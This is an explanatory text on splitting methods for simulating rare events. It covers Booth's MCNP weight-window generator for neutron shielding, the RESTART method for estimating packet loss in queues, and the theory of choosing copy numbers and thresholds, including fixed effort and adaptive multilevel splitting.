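### Estimating the importances during a run

Choosing one splitting factor per layer by hand is manageable, but a neutron's importance also depends on its energy. With 20 regions and five energy ranges, Booth faced 100 separate windows and had little experience to guide him. He therefore changed MCNP to estimate the importance of each region as it ran:

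importance = total score from particles that entered the region / total weight that entered it.

The *weight window generator* estimates the importance of each region from the scores of the particles that enter it, including the scores of their descendants. The user first runs the simulation with guessed importances, then sets the weight windows inversely proportional to the estimates and runs it again. The guesses can be rough, but they must get some particles to the detector in the first run.

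Early estimates can be poor. Booth (1985) illustrates the calculation with three particle histories in a slab of four regions, where particles score when they leave the fourth. The estimated importances are 0.25, 0.167, 0.5 and 0.75. The dip in the second region is the kind of chance error to expect from only three histories.

Booth tested the generator on a harder version of the concrete problem, in which 95% of the neutrons start at 2 MeV and 5% at 14 MeV. Windows based on position alone did about as well as ordinary splitting, but windows based on both position and energy raised the figure of merit from 6 to 43.

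They also exposed a mismatch between the source weights and the windows. In the first layer, the window ran from 0.05 to 0.25 for 14 MeV neutrons and from 9 to 45 for 2 MeV neutrons. Booth had set the second window by hand because the generator gave no value there. The two windows implied that the faster neutrons were 180 times as important, but every source neutron started with weight 1, which was outside both windows. Booth began drawing 90% of the source neutrons at 14 MeV, adjusting the weights to compensate, and the figure of merit rose to 75.

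The figure of merit was 72 with one faulty window corrected, and adding the exponential transform raised it to 126. When Booth kept the transform but removed the windows, it fell to about 1. At 80,000 source neutrons, the run without windows gave an estimate of 2.75 × 10⁻⁸ with a stated error of 31%, while the run with windows gave 4.85 × 10⁻⁸ with an error of 4%.

Booth had to supply many windows himself, including the 2 MeV window in the first layer, because the generator had returned zero wherever no particle went on to score. This happened mostly for slow neutrons far from the top of the concrete. MCNP turns a window off if its value is zero, so Booth filled the gaps by following the pattern of neighbouring values, and he did not recommend the generator for novices.

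Later versions of MCNP kept the method and made it easier to use. Culbertson and Hendricks (1999) assessed windows defined on a grid laid over the shield, which reduce the need to cut the shield into layers just for splitting. They tested these windows on five shielding problems for which experts had already tuned the importances. Martz and Turner (2017) used the generator in MCNP6 to make windows for a slab 100 cm thick, divided into ten disks.

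The generator still depends on particles reaching the detector during the trial run. The first example in Booth's (2012) guide for MCNP users is a generator that returns only zeroes. An analyst can avoid this problem by solving the adjoint equation approximately on a grid before the simulation begins. That calculation starts from the detector and works back toward the source, so it assigns an importance even to regions from which no simulated particle has scored.

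## Estimating overflow in telephone and data networks with RESTART

A network switch holds incoming packets of data in a buffer until it can send them on. If a packet arrives when the buffer is full, the switch drops it. Engineers want to know what share of packets a switch will drop over a long period, and for good equipment that share is tiny.

In the 1990s, overflow estimates were needed most urgently for ATM (asynchronous transfer mode), a broadband technology that carried voice, video and data in small packets of equal size. Görg and Schreiber (1996), in *The RESTART/LRE Method for Rare Event Simulation*, give the design target as a loss probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁰. They calculated how long crude simulation would take to check such a figure for a simple model with one server, room for 85 waiting packets, and a load of 0.8, meaning that packets arrive at 80% of the rate the server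 can handle. The true loss probability in this model is 9.26 × 10⁻¹⁰. Estimating it with a 10% error takes 2.8 × 10¹¹ simulated arrivals, or 324 days at 10,000 arrivals per second.

The formula for independent runs gives a requirement of only 1.1 × 10¹¹. The real requirement is 2.6 times higher because losses come in bunches. If one packet arrives when the buffer is full, the next one probably will too, so the second loss adds little information.

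### A simulation with no natural end

Unlike a neutron's history, which soon ends, a queue keeps running. It repeatedly fills a little and empties, and very rarely it overflows. Engineers want to know the long-run share of time that its buffer is full, or the share of packets that arrive when it is full. If packets arrive in bursts, the second share is larger than the first.

The program therefore has to measure how long the queue stays in the rare state, as well as how often it gets there. It also has to deal with copies that return to normal. When it copies a queue that is close to overflowing, most of the copies soon drain. If they all continue until the end of the simulation, the computer spends its time on half-empty queues that the original history already covers well. *The Rare Event Simulation Method RESTART* (Villén-Altamirano and Villén-Altamirano, 2011) argues that this waste had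 confined splitting to short simulations, in which little time remains after a visit to the important region.

One remedy is to cut the run into cycles that begin and end with an empty queue, as Glasserman and colleagues do, but long queues still take a long time to drain. Discarding copies that have fallen a long way and counting them as failures saves time, but it biases the estimate because a small fraction of them would have recovered. Glasserman and colleagues (1996), in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation*, calculated this bias for a single-server queue at load 0.5, with a threshold at each queue length up to 20. Discarding copies that have fallen five thresholds makes the estimate about 19% too low. Waiting until they have fallen ten reduces the bias to 0.4%, or to 2% if there are 50 thresholds.

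### Early attempts

Bayes (1970), in *Statistical Techniques for Simulation Models*, proposed repeating the important parts of a simulated history. Bayes called this "importance sampling", a name already used for the method of altering the model's probabilities, and the shared name has confused readers since.

Hopmans and Kleijnen (1979), in *Importance sampling in systems simulation: a practical failure?*, tried Bayes's method on a telephone problem. They simulated a *grading*, a network of servers in a telephone system, to estimate the probability that a caller finds every server busy. For practical reasons, they started each repeated stretch immediately after a call had been blocked. They then estimated the best length for the stretch and the best number of repetitions, but even with these settings the variance went up.

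Two features of the experiment probably explain the result. First, blocking was not very rare, with a probability between 0.1% and 5%. If calls were independent, crude simulation would need only 1,900 to 100,000 of them to reach a 10% error, so there was little to gain. Second, the copies started after a call had already been blocked. Repeating that period gives more information about how often further calls are blocked in the same busy spell, but not about how often such spells begin. To improve that estimate, the copies have to start before the rare event, while the system is still approaching it.

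### How RESTART works

Manuel and José Villén-Altamirano introduced the name RESTART, short for "repetitive simulation trials after reaching thresholds", in 1991. Their first analysis covered a single threshold, and they extended it to several in 1994.

The user chooses an importance function, a series of thresholds and a number R of paths for each threshold. For a single queue, the importance function can be the number of customers present.

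1. Start an ordinary simulation, called the *main trial*.
2. When the main trial rises across the first threshold, save its complete state and pause it.
3. Run R − 1 *retrials* from the saved state, one after another, each with its own random numbers. End each retrial when it falls back below the threshold at which it started.
4. Resume the main trial from the saved state. It is the last of the R paths, and the only one that continues after falling below the threshold.
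5. Follow the same procedure at every higher threshold, for the main trial and the retrials alike. For example, a retrial that started at the first threshold and rises across the second pauses there while R − 1 new retrials run, and then resumes.
6. Start a new set of retrials at every later upward crossing, even if the path has crossed that threshold before.
7. Give everything recorded between threshold i and the next one a weight of 1/Rⁱ. (If R varies, the weight is one divided by the product of the R values up to threshold i.)
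8. Add up the weighted time in the rare state, or the weighted number of packets that met a full buffer, and divide by the length of the main trial alone.

Saving the state takes more care than duplicating a neutron's punched card. The program has to store the number of waiting packets and anything else that affects the future, such as when the current packet will finish. If all R paths keep the same finishing time, they remain partly correlated until that time passes.

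A burst of arrivals can carry a path across two thresholds in one step. The program then treats the step as two simultaneous crossings. With R = 8 at both thresholds, the lower crossing splits the path into eight, and the upper crossing splits each of those into eight more, making 64 paths in all. Of these, 56 are retrials that end when they fall below the upper threshold, seven are retrials that end when they fall below the lower threshold, and one is the original path.

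### Why the estimate is unbiased

The main trial is a crude simulation, and pausing it for retrials does not change its course. If the program ignored every retrial, it would still get an unbiased estimate, though a very imprecise one.

Suppose there is one threshold, with the rare state, a full buffer, above it. In the main trial, packets are lost only between an upward crossing of the threshold and the next fall below it. At each upward crossing, R paths start from the same state and follow the same rules until they fall back below the threshold, so each has the same expected number of lost packets. Together they record, on average, R times as many losses as the main trial's path alone. Weighting each loss by 1/R restores the original average.

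Villén-Altamirano and Villén-Altamirano extend this to any number of thresholds by adding one at a time. Each new threshold multiplies the expected number of recorded losses by its R and divides the weight of each loss by the same R.

The argument holds only if all R paths stop under the same conditions, including the end of the simulation. Suppose the main trial is set to last a million arrivals and crosses a threshold ten arrivals before the end. The retrials from that crossing must also stop after ten arrivals if they are still above the threshold. If the program let them run on, they would record more losses on average than the main trial's path, and the estimate would be too high. As in any simulation of long-run behaviour, the program should also ignore the start of the run, when the queue still reflects its initial state.

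### A single-server queue with six thresholds

One example is a queue with one server, unlimited waiting room and a load of 0.5. Customers arrive independently at random moments, and the chance that the current service ends in the next second doesn't depend on how long it has lasted. The number of customers present therefore describes the state completely, and the long-run probability of finding n or more of them is (1/2)ⁿ. For 21 or more, it is 2⁻²¹, or about 4.8 × 10⁻⁷.

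The thresholds are at 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 customers, with R = 8 at each. This queue spends one eighth as much time at or above each threshold as at or above the previous one, so R = 8 suits it. The table shows the average numbers for a main trial of one million arrivals.

| Customers found on arrival | Arrivals in the main trial | Arrivals in all trials | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 875,000 | 875,000 | 1 |
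| 3–5 | 109,375 | 875,000 | 1/8 |
| 6–8 | 13,672 | 875,000 | 1/64 |
| 9–11 | 1,709 | 875,000 | 1/512 |
| 12–14 | 214 | 875,000 | 1/4,096 |
| 15–17 | 27 | 875,000 | 1/32,768 |
| 18–20 | 3.3 | 875,000 | 1/262,144 |
| 21 or more | 0.48 | 125,000 | 1/262,144 |

The main trial alone would probably record no customers arriving to find 21 or more ahead of them. With the retrials, the program records about 125,000. Each has weight 8⁻⁶, or 1/262,144, so together they count as 0.477 of an arrival. Dividing by the million arrivals in the main trial gives 4.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is the correct probability.

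The calculation takes 6.25 million simulated arrivals, with 875,000 in each of the first seven rows and 125,000 in the last. In a crude simulation of the same length, seven eighths of the arrivals would be in the first row.

Like the particles that emerge from a slab, the 125,000 rare arrivals share many ancestors. Paths cross each threshold upward about 125,000 times. The eight paths that follow a crossing together make an average of one upward crossing of the next threshold, with a variance of 21/8. Five such steps, from 3 customers to 18, add 13.1 to the variance. The last stage adds 8.6, partly because the rare arrivals come in bunches. Each crossing of the first threshold therefore leads to one rare arrival on average, with a variance of about 22. The relative error is roughly √(22/125,000), or 1.3%, whereas it would be 0.3% if the rare arrivals were independent.

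A crude simulation of 6.25 million arrivals would record about three rare ones, with a relative error of around 170%. Matching RESTART's 1.3% would take about 10¹¹ arrivals, roughly 17,000 times as many as RESTART uses. This gain is close to a best case because every path enters a threshold in the same state, R fits the thresholds perfectly, and the comparison leaves out the time spent saving and restoring states.

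### Keeping retrials alive for longer

Ending a retrial as soon as it falls below its threshold can be premature. In the example, a path that has just dropped from 18 customers to 17 has a 7/15 chance of climbing back to 18 before it drops below 15. By then RESTART may have ended seven of the eight paths from the last crossing. When the remaining path climbs back, the program starts seven new retrials from it. This replaces seven paths that had diverged with seven copies of one path, and the program has to save and restore the state again.

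In 1991, the Villén-Altamiranos proposed *hysteresis*, which starts and ends retrials at different levels. Retrials might start at 18 customers and end only when the queue falls below 16. A queue that hovers around 18 then no longer triggers a new set of retrials each time it climbs back to 18.

*An improved variant of the rare event simulation method RESTART* (Villén-Altamirano, 2019) applies the same idea in steps of whole thresholds. With *prolonged retrials* of depth 1, a retrial that starts at 18 customers ends when it falls below 15, and with depth 2 it ends when it falls below 12. A retrial that climbs back to 18 before then does not split again. The one path that continues further down takes on the weight of those that end, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

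In ordinary RESTART, a path with 16 customers always has weight 8⁻⁵. With prolonged retrials, a path that has come down from 18 customers to 16 without ending still has weight 8⁻⁶, so the program must remember the threshold at which each path last split.

This detail is easy to get wrong. In *Replicating Restart with Prolonged Retrials*, Budde and Hartmanns set out to reproduce the method from its published descriptions. At first they based the weight on a path's current position, and one of their two programs gave slightly low estimates for some models. They found the mistake only after asking the original author for his code. They had also misread which states count as threshold 0, where all retrials end. This error also made the estimates too low, and the bias grew with depth. Small biases like these are hard to notice because a simulation's random error can hide them.

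### Running one stage at a time

RESTART finishes all the retrials from a crossing before it resumes the path that made the crossing, while other versions of splitting complete one stage for every path before they begin the next.

In its simplest form, Görg and Schreiber's version uses two runs and one intermediate level. The first run estimates how often the queue reaches that level and records the current packet's remaining service time at each upward crossing. The second run simulates the queue only above that level. Whenever the queue drops below it, the program puts the queue back at the level and draws a remaining service time from the recorded values. Multiplying the results of the two runs gives the loss probability.

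For the 85-packet buffer, the best intermediate level is about 42 packets. The calculation then takes 87 million arrivals and 2.4 hours, compared with 324 days for crude simulation. With a 34-packet buffer, one intermediate level cuts the number of arrivals by a factor of 11, and three levels cut it by a factor of 18. However, putting the queue back changes the random process slightly. Görg and Schreiber assume that the effect is negligible. They checked the results against exact formulas for the simple queue, but this is a weaker guarantee than the proof for RESTART.

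In *A Comparison of RESTART Implementations*, Garvels and Kroese (1998) keep the true process and fix the number of paths in each stage. If 40 paths reach a threshold and the budget for the next stage is 200 paths, the program starts five from each saved state. The number of paths cannot die away gradually or explode, as it can when every crossing produces the same number of copies. However, the program needs memory for all the saved states. Garvels and Kroese also showed, for a two-stage simulation, that picking a saved state at random for each new path gives a higher variance than dividing the paths equally among the saved states. Their version estimates the probability that a queue overflows before it empties, so finding the long-run share of lost packets takes a further calculation.

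### How much of RESTART was new

Glasserman and colleagues regard RESTART as an application of splitting, and Garvels and Kroese call the two techniques similar. Manuel and José Villén-Altamirano, who introduced RESTART, accept splitting as a precedent but stress two differences. In their account, splitting copies a history only the first time it enters a more important region, and the copies continue to the end of the simulation. RESTART makes retrials every time a history enters the region and ends them when they leave it.

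The first difference is doubtful, because in 1951 Kahn and Harris had already mentioned splitting at every crossing. The second has a precedent in Russian roulette, which thins out particles heading back through a shield, but RESTART makes the outcome less random. If roulette were applied to eight paths on their way down, each with a one-in-eight chance of surviving, zero, one or several could survive, whereas RESTART always keeps exactly one.

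The Villén-Altamiranos credit Bayes with introducing RESTART in 1970, and say that the few applications before 1991 had produced poor gains or failed outright. They claim to have added a version suited to simulations with no natural end, a formula for its variance, and advice on choosing thresholds and numbers of retrials. This seems fair. The parts were old, but Hopmans and Kleijnen had the basic idea of repeating important stretches of a simulation and could not get a worthwhile gain from it.

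Ending retrials early saves work. *The Barrier Method* (2010), a paper on calculating very long waiting times, credits RESTART with partly solving the problem of paths that wander back, because most of them end when they leave the important region. *Splitting Algorithms for Rare Events of Semimartingale Reflecting Brownian motions* (2019) compares RESTART with splitting on a two-dimensional random process confined to positive values. RESTART needed much less computing, which made it practical to simulate rarer events.

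With prolonged retrials of depth 0, the method is ordinary RESTART. As the depth grows, paths last longer after falling back and split less often when they recover, so the method becomes more like splitting in cycles. In a 2018 paper, José Villén-Altamirano compared RESTART and splitting, including depths 0, 1 and 2. Budde and Hartmanns list the paper's results for three queues in a row and for a network of seven queues, with rare-event probabilities between about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Each entry below gives the number of simulation runs needed for a 95% confidence interval of about ±10%, followed by the computing time.

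| System | Depth 0 (RESTART) | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three queues, exponential times | 120 runs, 54 s | 88 runs, 35 s | 78 runs, 38 s |
| Three queues, other distributions | 95 runs, 137 s | 65 runs, 90 s | 55 runs, 90 s |
| Seven queues, exponential times | 42 runs, 16 s | 28 runs, 12 s | 27 runs, 12 s |
| Seven queues, other distributions | 54 runs, 56 s | 44 runs, 52 s | 30 runs, 32 s |

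Prolonging the retrials by one or two thresholds cut the computing time by between a quarter and two fifths, but prolonging them further brought no more savings. In 2019, Villén-Altamirano tested this on two queues in series, prolonging the retrials by up to four thresholds. The number of runs kept falling, from 3,909 without prolongation to 2,458 with four thresholds, but each run took longer. The total time fell from 2,906 seconds without prolongation to 2,091 with two thresholds, then rose to 3,188 with four.

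Budde and Hartmanns found the same pattern with their own two programs and with an adapted copy of the original code. In all three, depth 1 was the fastest setting for the two queues, and depth 4 took 60% to 70% longer. They warn against drawing strong conclusions about the exact best depth for the other systems, because the confidence intervals were wide and the results varied a lot with the random numbers. They also suspect an error in the 2018 paper or in its description of the model. For three queues with non-exponential times, the paper gives a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, while all three programs, including the adapted original, gave values between 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 10 × 10⁻¹⁵.

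## Choosing the number of copies and the thresholds

In the RESTART example, R = 8 suited the queue because the queue spent one eighth as much time above each threshold as above the previous one. For most systems, nobody knows these ratios in advance, and an error in R compounds from one threshold to the next. After 20 stages, about 1% of the original number of paths are left if the number shrinks by a fifth at every stage, and there are about 38 times as many as at the start if it grows by a fifth.

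### Paths as generations of a family

Kahn and Harris had noticed that split particles form family trees, and Glasserman and colleagues used this idea to find the best number of copies, R. They treated the paths that reach successive thresholds as generations of a *branching process*, a population in which each individual independently has a random number of children. A path that reaches a threshold continues as R copies, and its children are the copies that reach the next threshold. In the simplest model, every copy does so with the same probability p, so a path has m = Rp children on average.

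Suppose a run has k stages and begins with R paths from the initial state. Each attempt to get from one threshold to the next is a trial. The first stage has R trials, and the average number of trials is multiplied by m from each stage to the next. If every trial costs the same, then

work per run = R(1 + m + m² + … + mᵏ⁻¹).

The run's estimate is the number of paths that complete the last stage, divided by Rᵏ. Each stage adds its own contribution to the squared relative error. One trial has a squared relative error of (1 − p)/p, and stage j has Rmʲ⁻¹ trials on average, so the stage contributes (1 − p)/(pRmʲ⁻¹), which simplifies to (1 − p)/mʲ. Therefore

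squared relative error per run = (1 − p)(1/m + 1/m² + … + 1/mᵏ).

If Rp is below 1, the population tends to die out. The work never exceeds R/(1 − m), however many stages there are, but the error terms grow geometrically.

If Rp is above 1, the squared relative error never exceeds (1 − p)/(m − 1), but the work grows geometrically and the program spends most of it on closely related paths.

If Rp is exactly 1, every term in both sums is 1. The squared relative error is then k(1 − p) and the work is Rk, so both grow only linearly with the number of stages.

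Multiplying the two formulas shows that R = 1/p is the best choice. Since R/m = 1/p, the product is

((1 − p)/p) × (1 + m + … + mᵏ⁻¹) × (1 + 1/m + … + 1/mᵏ⁻¹).

Multiplying out the last two brackets gives k² terms. Of these, k equal 1, and the rest form pairs such as m³ + 1/m³. Each pair adds up to more than 2 unless m = 1, when it equals 2. The product is therefore smallest at m = 1, where it equals k²(1 − p)/p.

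### Six stages of one in ten

For the one-in-a-million event with six stages and p = 0.1, the best choice is R = 10. The squared relative error per run is 6 × 0.9 = 5.4, so a relative error of 10% requires 540 runs. Each run takes 60 trials on average, so the total is 32,400 trials, the same as before. Only about a quarter of the runs produce any paths that reach the rare event, and those runs produce four such paths on average.

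The table shows what happens with other values of R.

| R | Rp | Squared relative error per run | Trials per run | Trials for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (crude simulation) | 0.1 | 999,999 | 1.1 | 111 million |
| 5 | 0.5 | 113 | 9.8 | 112,000 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 12.7 | 30 | 37,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.4 | 60 | 32,400 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 119 | 36,000 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.89 | 1,260 | 112,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 11 million | 111 million |

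Halving the best R multiplies the product of variance and work by the same factor as doubling it, because the product is the same for m and 1/m. That factor is 3.4 with six stages and more than 5,000 with 20.

Glasserman and colleagues call the choice R = 1/p *asymptotically optimal*. Variance can't be negative, so the average square of an unbiased estimate is at least the square of the probability being estimated. As the event gets rarer, the average square under crude simulation falls only as fast as the probability. With R = 1/p, it falls as fast as the square of the probability, apart from a factor of k. Multiplying the average square by the work raises this factor to k². If later trials take longer, because a long queue takes longer to empty, the factor becomes k³, and R = 1/p is still asymptotically optimal.

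### When paths cross a threshold in different states

The success probability usually depends on the state in which a path crosses a threshold. Suppose a queue's server sometimes breaks down. If the server is working when a path crosses a threshold, the path might have a 0.1 probability of reaching the next threshold with the server working and a 0.1 probability of reaching it with the server broken. If the server is broken when the path crosses, both probabilities might be 0.3.

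Glasserman and colleagues put such probabilities in a matrix, with a row for each state at one threshold and a column for each state at the next. The best R is one divided by the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Without splitting, the population would, in the long run, be multiplied by this eigenvalue at each stage. In this example, the server is broken in half the crossings at every later threshold, so the average success probability settles at (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4, and the best R is 2.5.

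The result also holds if the matrix changes from one threshold to the next, as long as it approaches a limit. But it requires a limited number of crossing states, which some simple networks of two queues don't have.

### Trying different numbers of copies

Glasserman and colleagues tested the theory on a system much like the queue with breakdowns. Ordinary jobs arrive at a service centre at random. One special job circulates between this centre and another, and the first centre interrupts its ordinary work whenever the special job arrives. The rare event is that 40 ordinary jobs accumulate before the first centre is empty again. They calculated its exact probability, 2.02 × 10⁻¹⁵, by solving linear equations.

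They put a threshold at every second job, which gives 20 stages, and ran each value of R for about 500 seconds. The ideal R, calculated from the exact answer, was 5.4.

| R | Estimate | Reported relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.77 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 182% |
| 4 | 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 17% |
| 5 | 1.98 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 6.2% |
| 6 | 2.06 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 7.1% |
| 7 | 1.96 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 13% |
| 8 | 1.49 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 34% |
| 9 | 2.92 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 113% |

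With R = 9, the average population grows about 25,000-fold over the 20 stages, so the program can follow very few starting paths to the end. In 500 seconds, it completed 490,000 starting paths with R = 5 but only 1,150 with R = 8.

With R = 3, the average population shrinks by a factor of more than 100,000. Over ten stages the shrinkage was tolerable. For a build-up of 20 jobs, which has a probability of 3.91 × 10⁻⁸, the relative error with R = 3 was only 8.9%. In a version of the system with a faster second centre, R = 2 was far below the ideal of 4.1, and no path reached 40 jobs, so the estimate was zero.

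### The trouble with rounding

The ideal R is rarely a whole number. When Glasserman and colleagues put a threshold at every job instead of every second job, the ideal R fell to 2.33, and they rounded it to 2. Over 40 stages, this rounding shrinks the population by a factor of several hundred. They estimated that an average of 0.001 paths reached the end, and the relative error rose to 20%.

The paper gives the estimate from this run as 2.05 × 10⁻¹⁶, ten times too low. This is probably a misprint for 2.05 × 10⁻¹⁵, because the digits almost match the true value and a run with a 20% error should not be off by a factor of ten. Even if it is a misprint, the error was more than three times as large as with the wider spacing.

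The remedy is to choose R at random for each crossing, as Booth did for his 2.15-way splitting. Here the program makes three copies with probability 0.33 and two with probability 0.67. With this change, the estimate was 2.06 × 10⁻¹⁵ with a relative error of 6.3%.

Randomizing the number of copies, R, adds little variance. Each stage contributes 1 − p + p² × Var(R) to the squared relative error, where Var(R) is the variance of R. For an average of 2.33 copies, this is about 7% more than if the program could make exactly 2.33 copies every time. Choosing between the two nearest whole numbers keeps Var(R) as small as possible.

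In practice the user has to estimate the ideal R from a short pilot run. The next table shows the relative errors Glasserman and colleagues reported when they deliberately used the wrong average R, with thresholds still two jobs apart.

| Average R | 40 jobs (2 × 10⁻¹⁵) | 60 jobs (1 × 10⁻²²) | 80 jobs (5 × 10⁻³⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% too low | 9.9% | 24% | 57% |
| Ideal | 5.9% | 9.2% | 12% |
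| 23% too high | 12% | 39% | 107% |

The rarer the event, the more accurately the user needs to know R. A queue fed by 20 sources that switch on and off, a common model of bursty ATM traffic, behaved similarly. For a probability of 2.33 × 10⁻²¹, the relative error was 16% with the ideal R and 39% with an R 23% too high.

### Giving up on unpromising paths

All these runs discarded any path that fell ten jobs below its starting threshold and counted it as a failure. When Glasserman and colleagues repeated some of the runs without this cut-off, using the same computing time, the relative error rose from 5.9% to 8.0% for 40 jobs and from 12% to 22% for 80 jobs.

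The cut-off matters more for 80 jobs because without it, the program would have to simulate a long fall after each abandoned attempt from a high threshold. The cut-off reduced the average trial from 75 simulated events to 17, and the program got through 3.4 times as many starting paths. The program simulated fewer events in total, 66 million instead of 87 million, because it spent more of its time copying states and switching between paths.

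Discarding paths in this way causes a bias, though it was too small to notice in these results. L'Ecuyer and colleagues describe several ways to avoid it, all related to Russian roulette. The simplest is to play roulette with each path that falls to a certain lower threshold. The number of survivors varies less if the program instead keeps, say, every third path that falls past the threshold and triples its weight, starting the count at a random position. The start is random because if the program always kept the third, sixth and ninth paths, the first would never survive and the estimate could be biased.

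A path that falls a long way and then recovers can end up with a very large weight. To prevent this, the program can split surviving paths again on their way back up instead of changing their weights. In a test on two queues with an overflow probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹, these methods made splitting roughly three times as efficient, with or without the extra splitting.

### How far apart to put the thresholds

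With R = 1/p, the product of variance and work is proportional to k²(1 − p)/p. Placing the thresholds closer together raises p, which makes each stage easier to pass, but it also increases the number of stages k. For an event of probability γ, k equals ln γ/ln p, so the best p minimises (1 − p)/(p(ln p)²).

Garvels and Kroese left out the factor 1 − p and found that p should be e⁻², or about 0.135, with R = e², or about 7.4. The Villén-Altamiranos had recommended the same values for RESTART in 1994. Keeping the factor moves the best p to about 0.20, with five copies, but p = 0.135 takes only 3% more computing than this optimum. Choosing p = 0.1 takes 10% more, and p = 0.5 takes 35% more. The increase is large only when the thresholds are very far apart, as with p = 0.01, which triples the computing.

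Villén-Altamirano and Villén-Altamirano later changed their advice for RESTART. They now recommend placing thresholds as close together as possible, which in practice means p = 1/2 and R = 2, since R = 1 would not split the path at all. (L'Ecuyer and colleagues describe the new advice as making p as small as possible, but this appears to be a slip.)

The two recommendations differ because they are based on different measures of work. The calculation that gives 0.20 treats every trial as the same amount of work, however close the next threshold is. This is reasonable if most failed paths have to run until the queue is empty. In RESTART, a retrial ends when it falls below the threshold where it started, so retrials get shorter as the thresholds get closer, and extra thresholds add little work.

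### The gain from RESTART

The Villén-Altamiranos measure the benefit of RESTART by its *gain*, the computing time that crude simulation needs for a given precision divided by the time that RESTART needs. For a rare event of probability P,

gain = 1/(P(1 − ln P)² × fV × fO × fR × fT).

Each of the four factors describes a different source of inefficiency. If all of them equal 1, the gain is about 4,600 for P = 10⁻⁶, 17 million for 10⁻¹⁰ and 91 billion for 10⁻¹⁴. In the Villén-Altamiranos' example, where each simulated event takes 0.1 milliseconds, crude simulation would take 11 hours for the first probability and ideal RESTART 9 seconds. The times would be 13 years and 23 seconds for the second, and 127,000 years and 44 seconds for the third.

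The factor fT measures the loss from thresholds that are too far apart. It is at most 1.04 if the system spends half as much time above each threshold as above the previous one, 1.53 if it spends a tenth as much, and 4.62 if it spends a hundredth as much. A queue can only grow by whole customers, so the user may not be able to choose the spacing, but the loss is usually modest.

The factor fR measures the loss from using the wrong number of retrials. It depends on how the total amount of splitting up to each threshold compares with the ideal total. If the ratio of the two stays between 0.8 and 1.2 at every threshold, for example, fR is at most 1.2/0.8 = 1.5.

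The user can therefore also correct for rounding by choosing, at each threshold, the whole number that brings the running product closest to its ideal. If the ideal were 2.33 at every threshold, the first five choices would be 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, which multiply to 72, compared with an ideal of 69. Choosing 2 every time would give 32, and the shortfall would grow with each further threshold.

The factor fO covers the time spent evaluating the importance function and saving and restoring states. It is larger for systems with many variables. Hysteresis reduces it, as does copying the program's memory in one block instead of saving the variables one at a time.

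The last factor, fV, is usually the most serious. It grows when paths cross the same threshold in states with very different chances of reaching the rare event. This can happen because the importance function is poor or because a single random draw determines too much of the simulation. For example, if a program draws the length of a whole burst of packets when the first packet arrives, a long burst can make overflow far more likely, and all the retrials from a later crossing share that burst length. The Villén-Altamiranos recommend deciding after each packet whether another will follow. This keeps the distribution of burst lengths the same but lets the retrials differ in how the current burst continues.

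Splitting remains far faster than crude simulation even with moderate losses from all four sources. With fV = 3, fO = 2, fR = 1.5 and fT = 1.53, the calculation for P = 10⁻¹⁰ would take about five minutes instead of 23 seconds, while crude simulation would take 13 years.

### Fixing the number of trials instead

The program described so far uses *fixed splitting*, making the same number of copies, at least on average, at every threshold crossing. The main alternative is *fixed effort*, in which Garvels and Kroese set the number of trials for each stage and divide them among the saved states.

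With fixed effort, the user doesn't need to know p in advance. The estimate is the product of the success rates observed at each stage. If no path reaches the next threshold, the run fails and the estimate is zero.

The drawback is the memory needed for all the saved states. Fixed splitting needs only one saved state per threshold if it follows each path and its descendants to the end before starting the next. The difference matters most for a large network, whose state can include thousands of variables and scheduled events.

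Fixed effort is also slightly less precise than fixed splitting with a perfectly chosen R. L'Ecuyer and colleagues compare the two under the assumption that every trial has the same success probability. With n trials at each of k stages, fixed effort has a squared relative error of

(1 + (1 − p)/(pn))ᵏ − 1,

while fixed splitting has k(1 − p)/(pn) if it starts with n paths. For 20 stages with p = 0.1 and n = 100, these come to 4.6 and 1.8. With n = 1,000 they are 0.196 and 0.180, so the difference almost disappears if the user can afford a reasonable number of trials. L'Ecuyer and colleagues generally prefer fixed effort, because the ideal R is unknown in real applications and fixed splitting is extremely sensitive to it.

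Garvels and Kroese compared the methods on two queues in series, estimating the probability that the second queue reaches 20 or 60 customers before the system empties. When the second queue was the bottleneck, variance times computing time was lower with fixed effort by a factor of 1.5 for 20 customers and 1.8 for 60. When the first queue was the bottleneck, the factors were 7 and 27.

Garvels and Kroese also simulated a production line with three machines, where the probability of interest was about 8 × 10⁻⁶. Variance times computing time was 0.0031 when they divided the trials equally among the saved states and 0.0038 when they started each trial from a saved state picked at random, compared with 0.014 for importance sampling and 0.74 for crude simulation. They caution that these results do not show that splitting is better than importance sampling in general, since that would require a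 closer look at how they had programmed each method.

### Letting the paths set the thresholds

Fixed effort removes the need to choose R, but the user still has to place the thresholds. Garvels had suggested finding them in a trial run that takes about a tenth of the computing effort. Cérou and Guyader (2007), in *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation*, showed that one run can find the thresholds and estimate the probability at the same time. Their method, *adaptive multilevel splitting*, works like this for a quantity that tends to fall back to zero and very rarely climbs to some high target:

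1. Simulate n paths until each has returned to zero, and record the highest point each one reached.
2. Sort these peaks and keep a fixed share p of the paths, say the top 10%. The highest peak among the others becomes the first threshold.
3. Replace each of the other paths with a new one that starts at the threshold and runs until it returns to zero.
4. Sort all n peaks again, set the next threshold in the same way, and repeat until the new threshold would be at or above the target.
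5. If this took N rounds of replacement and a share r of the final paths reached the target, estimate the probability as r × pᴺ.

For example, suppose the program keeps the best 100 of 1,000 paths in each round. If it replaces paths five times and 130 of the final 1,000 reach the target, the estimate is 0.13 × 10⁻⁵, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁶.

Cérou and Guyader tried the method on a continuous random motion that starts at 1, drifts downward, and has a probability of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ of reaching 12 before 0. With 20,000 paths, the relative error was about 5%. Crude simulation would need more than a trillion paths to match that. Cérou and Guyader also proved that when the number of paths n is large, the variance is the same as with fixed thresholds in the ideal positions. The main extra computation is sorting the peaks, which multiplies the work by roughly log n.

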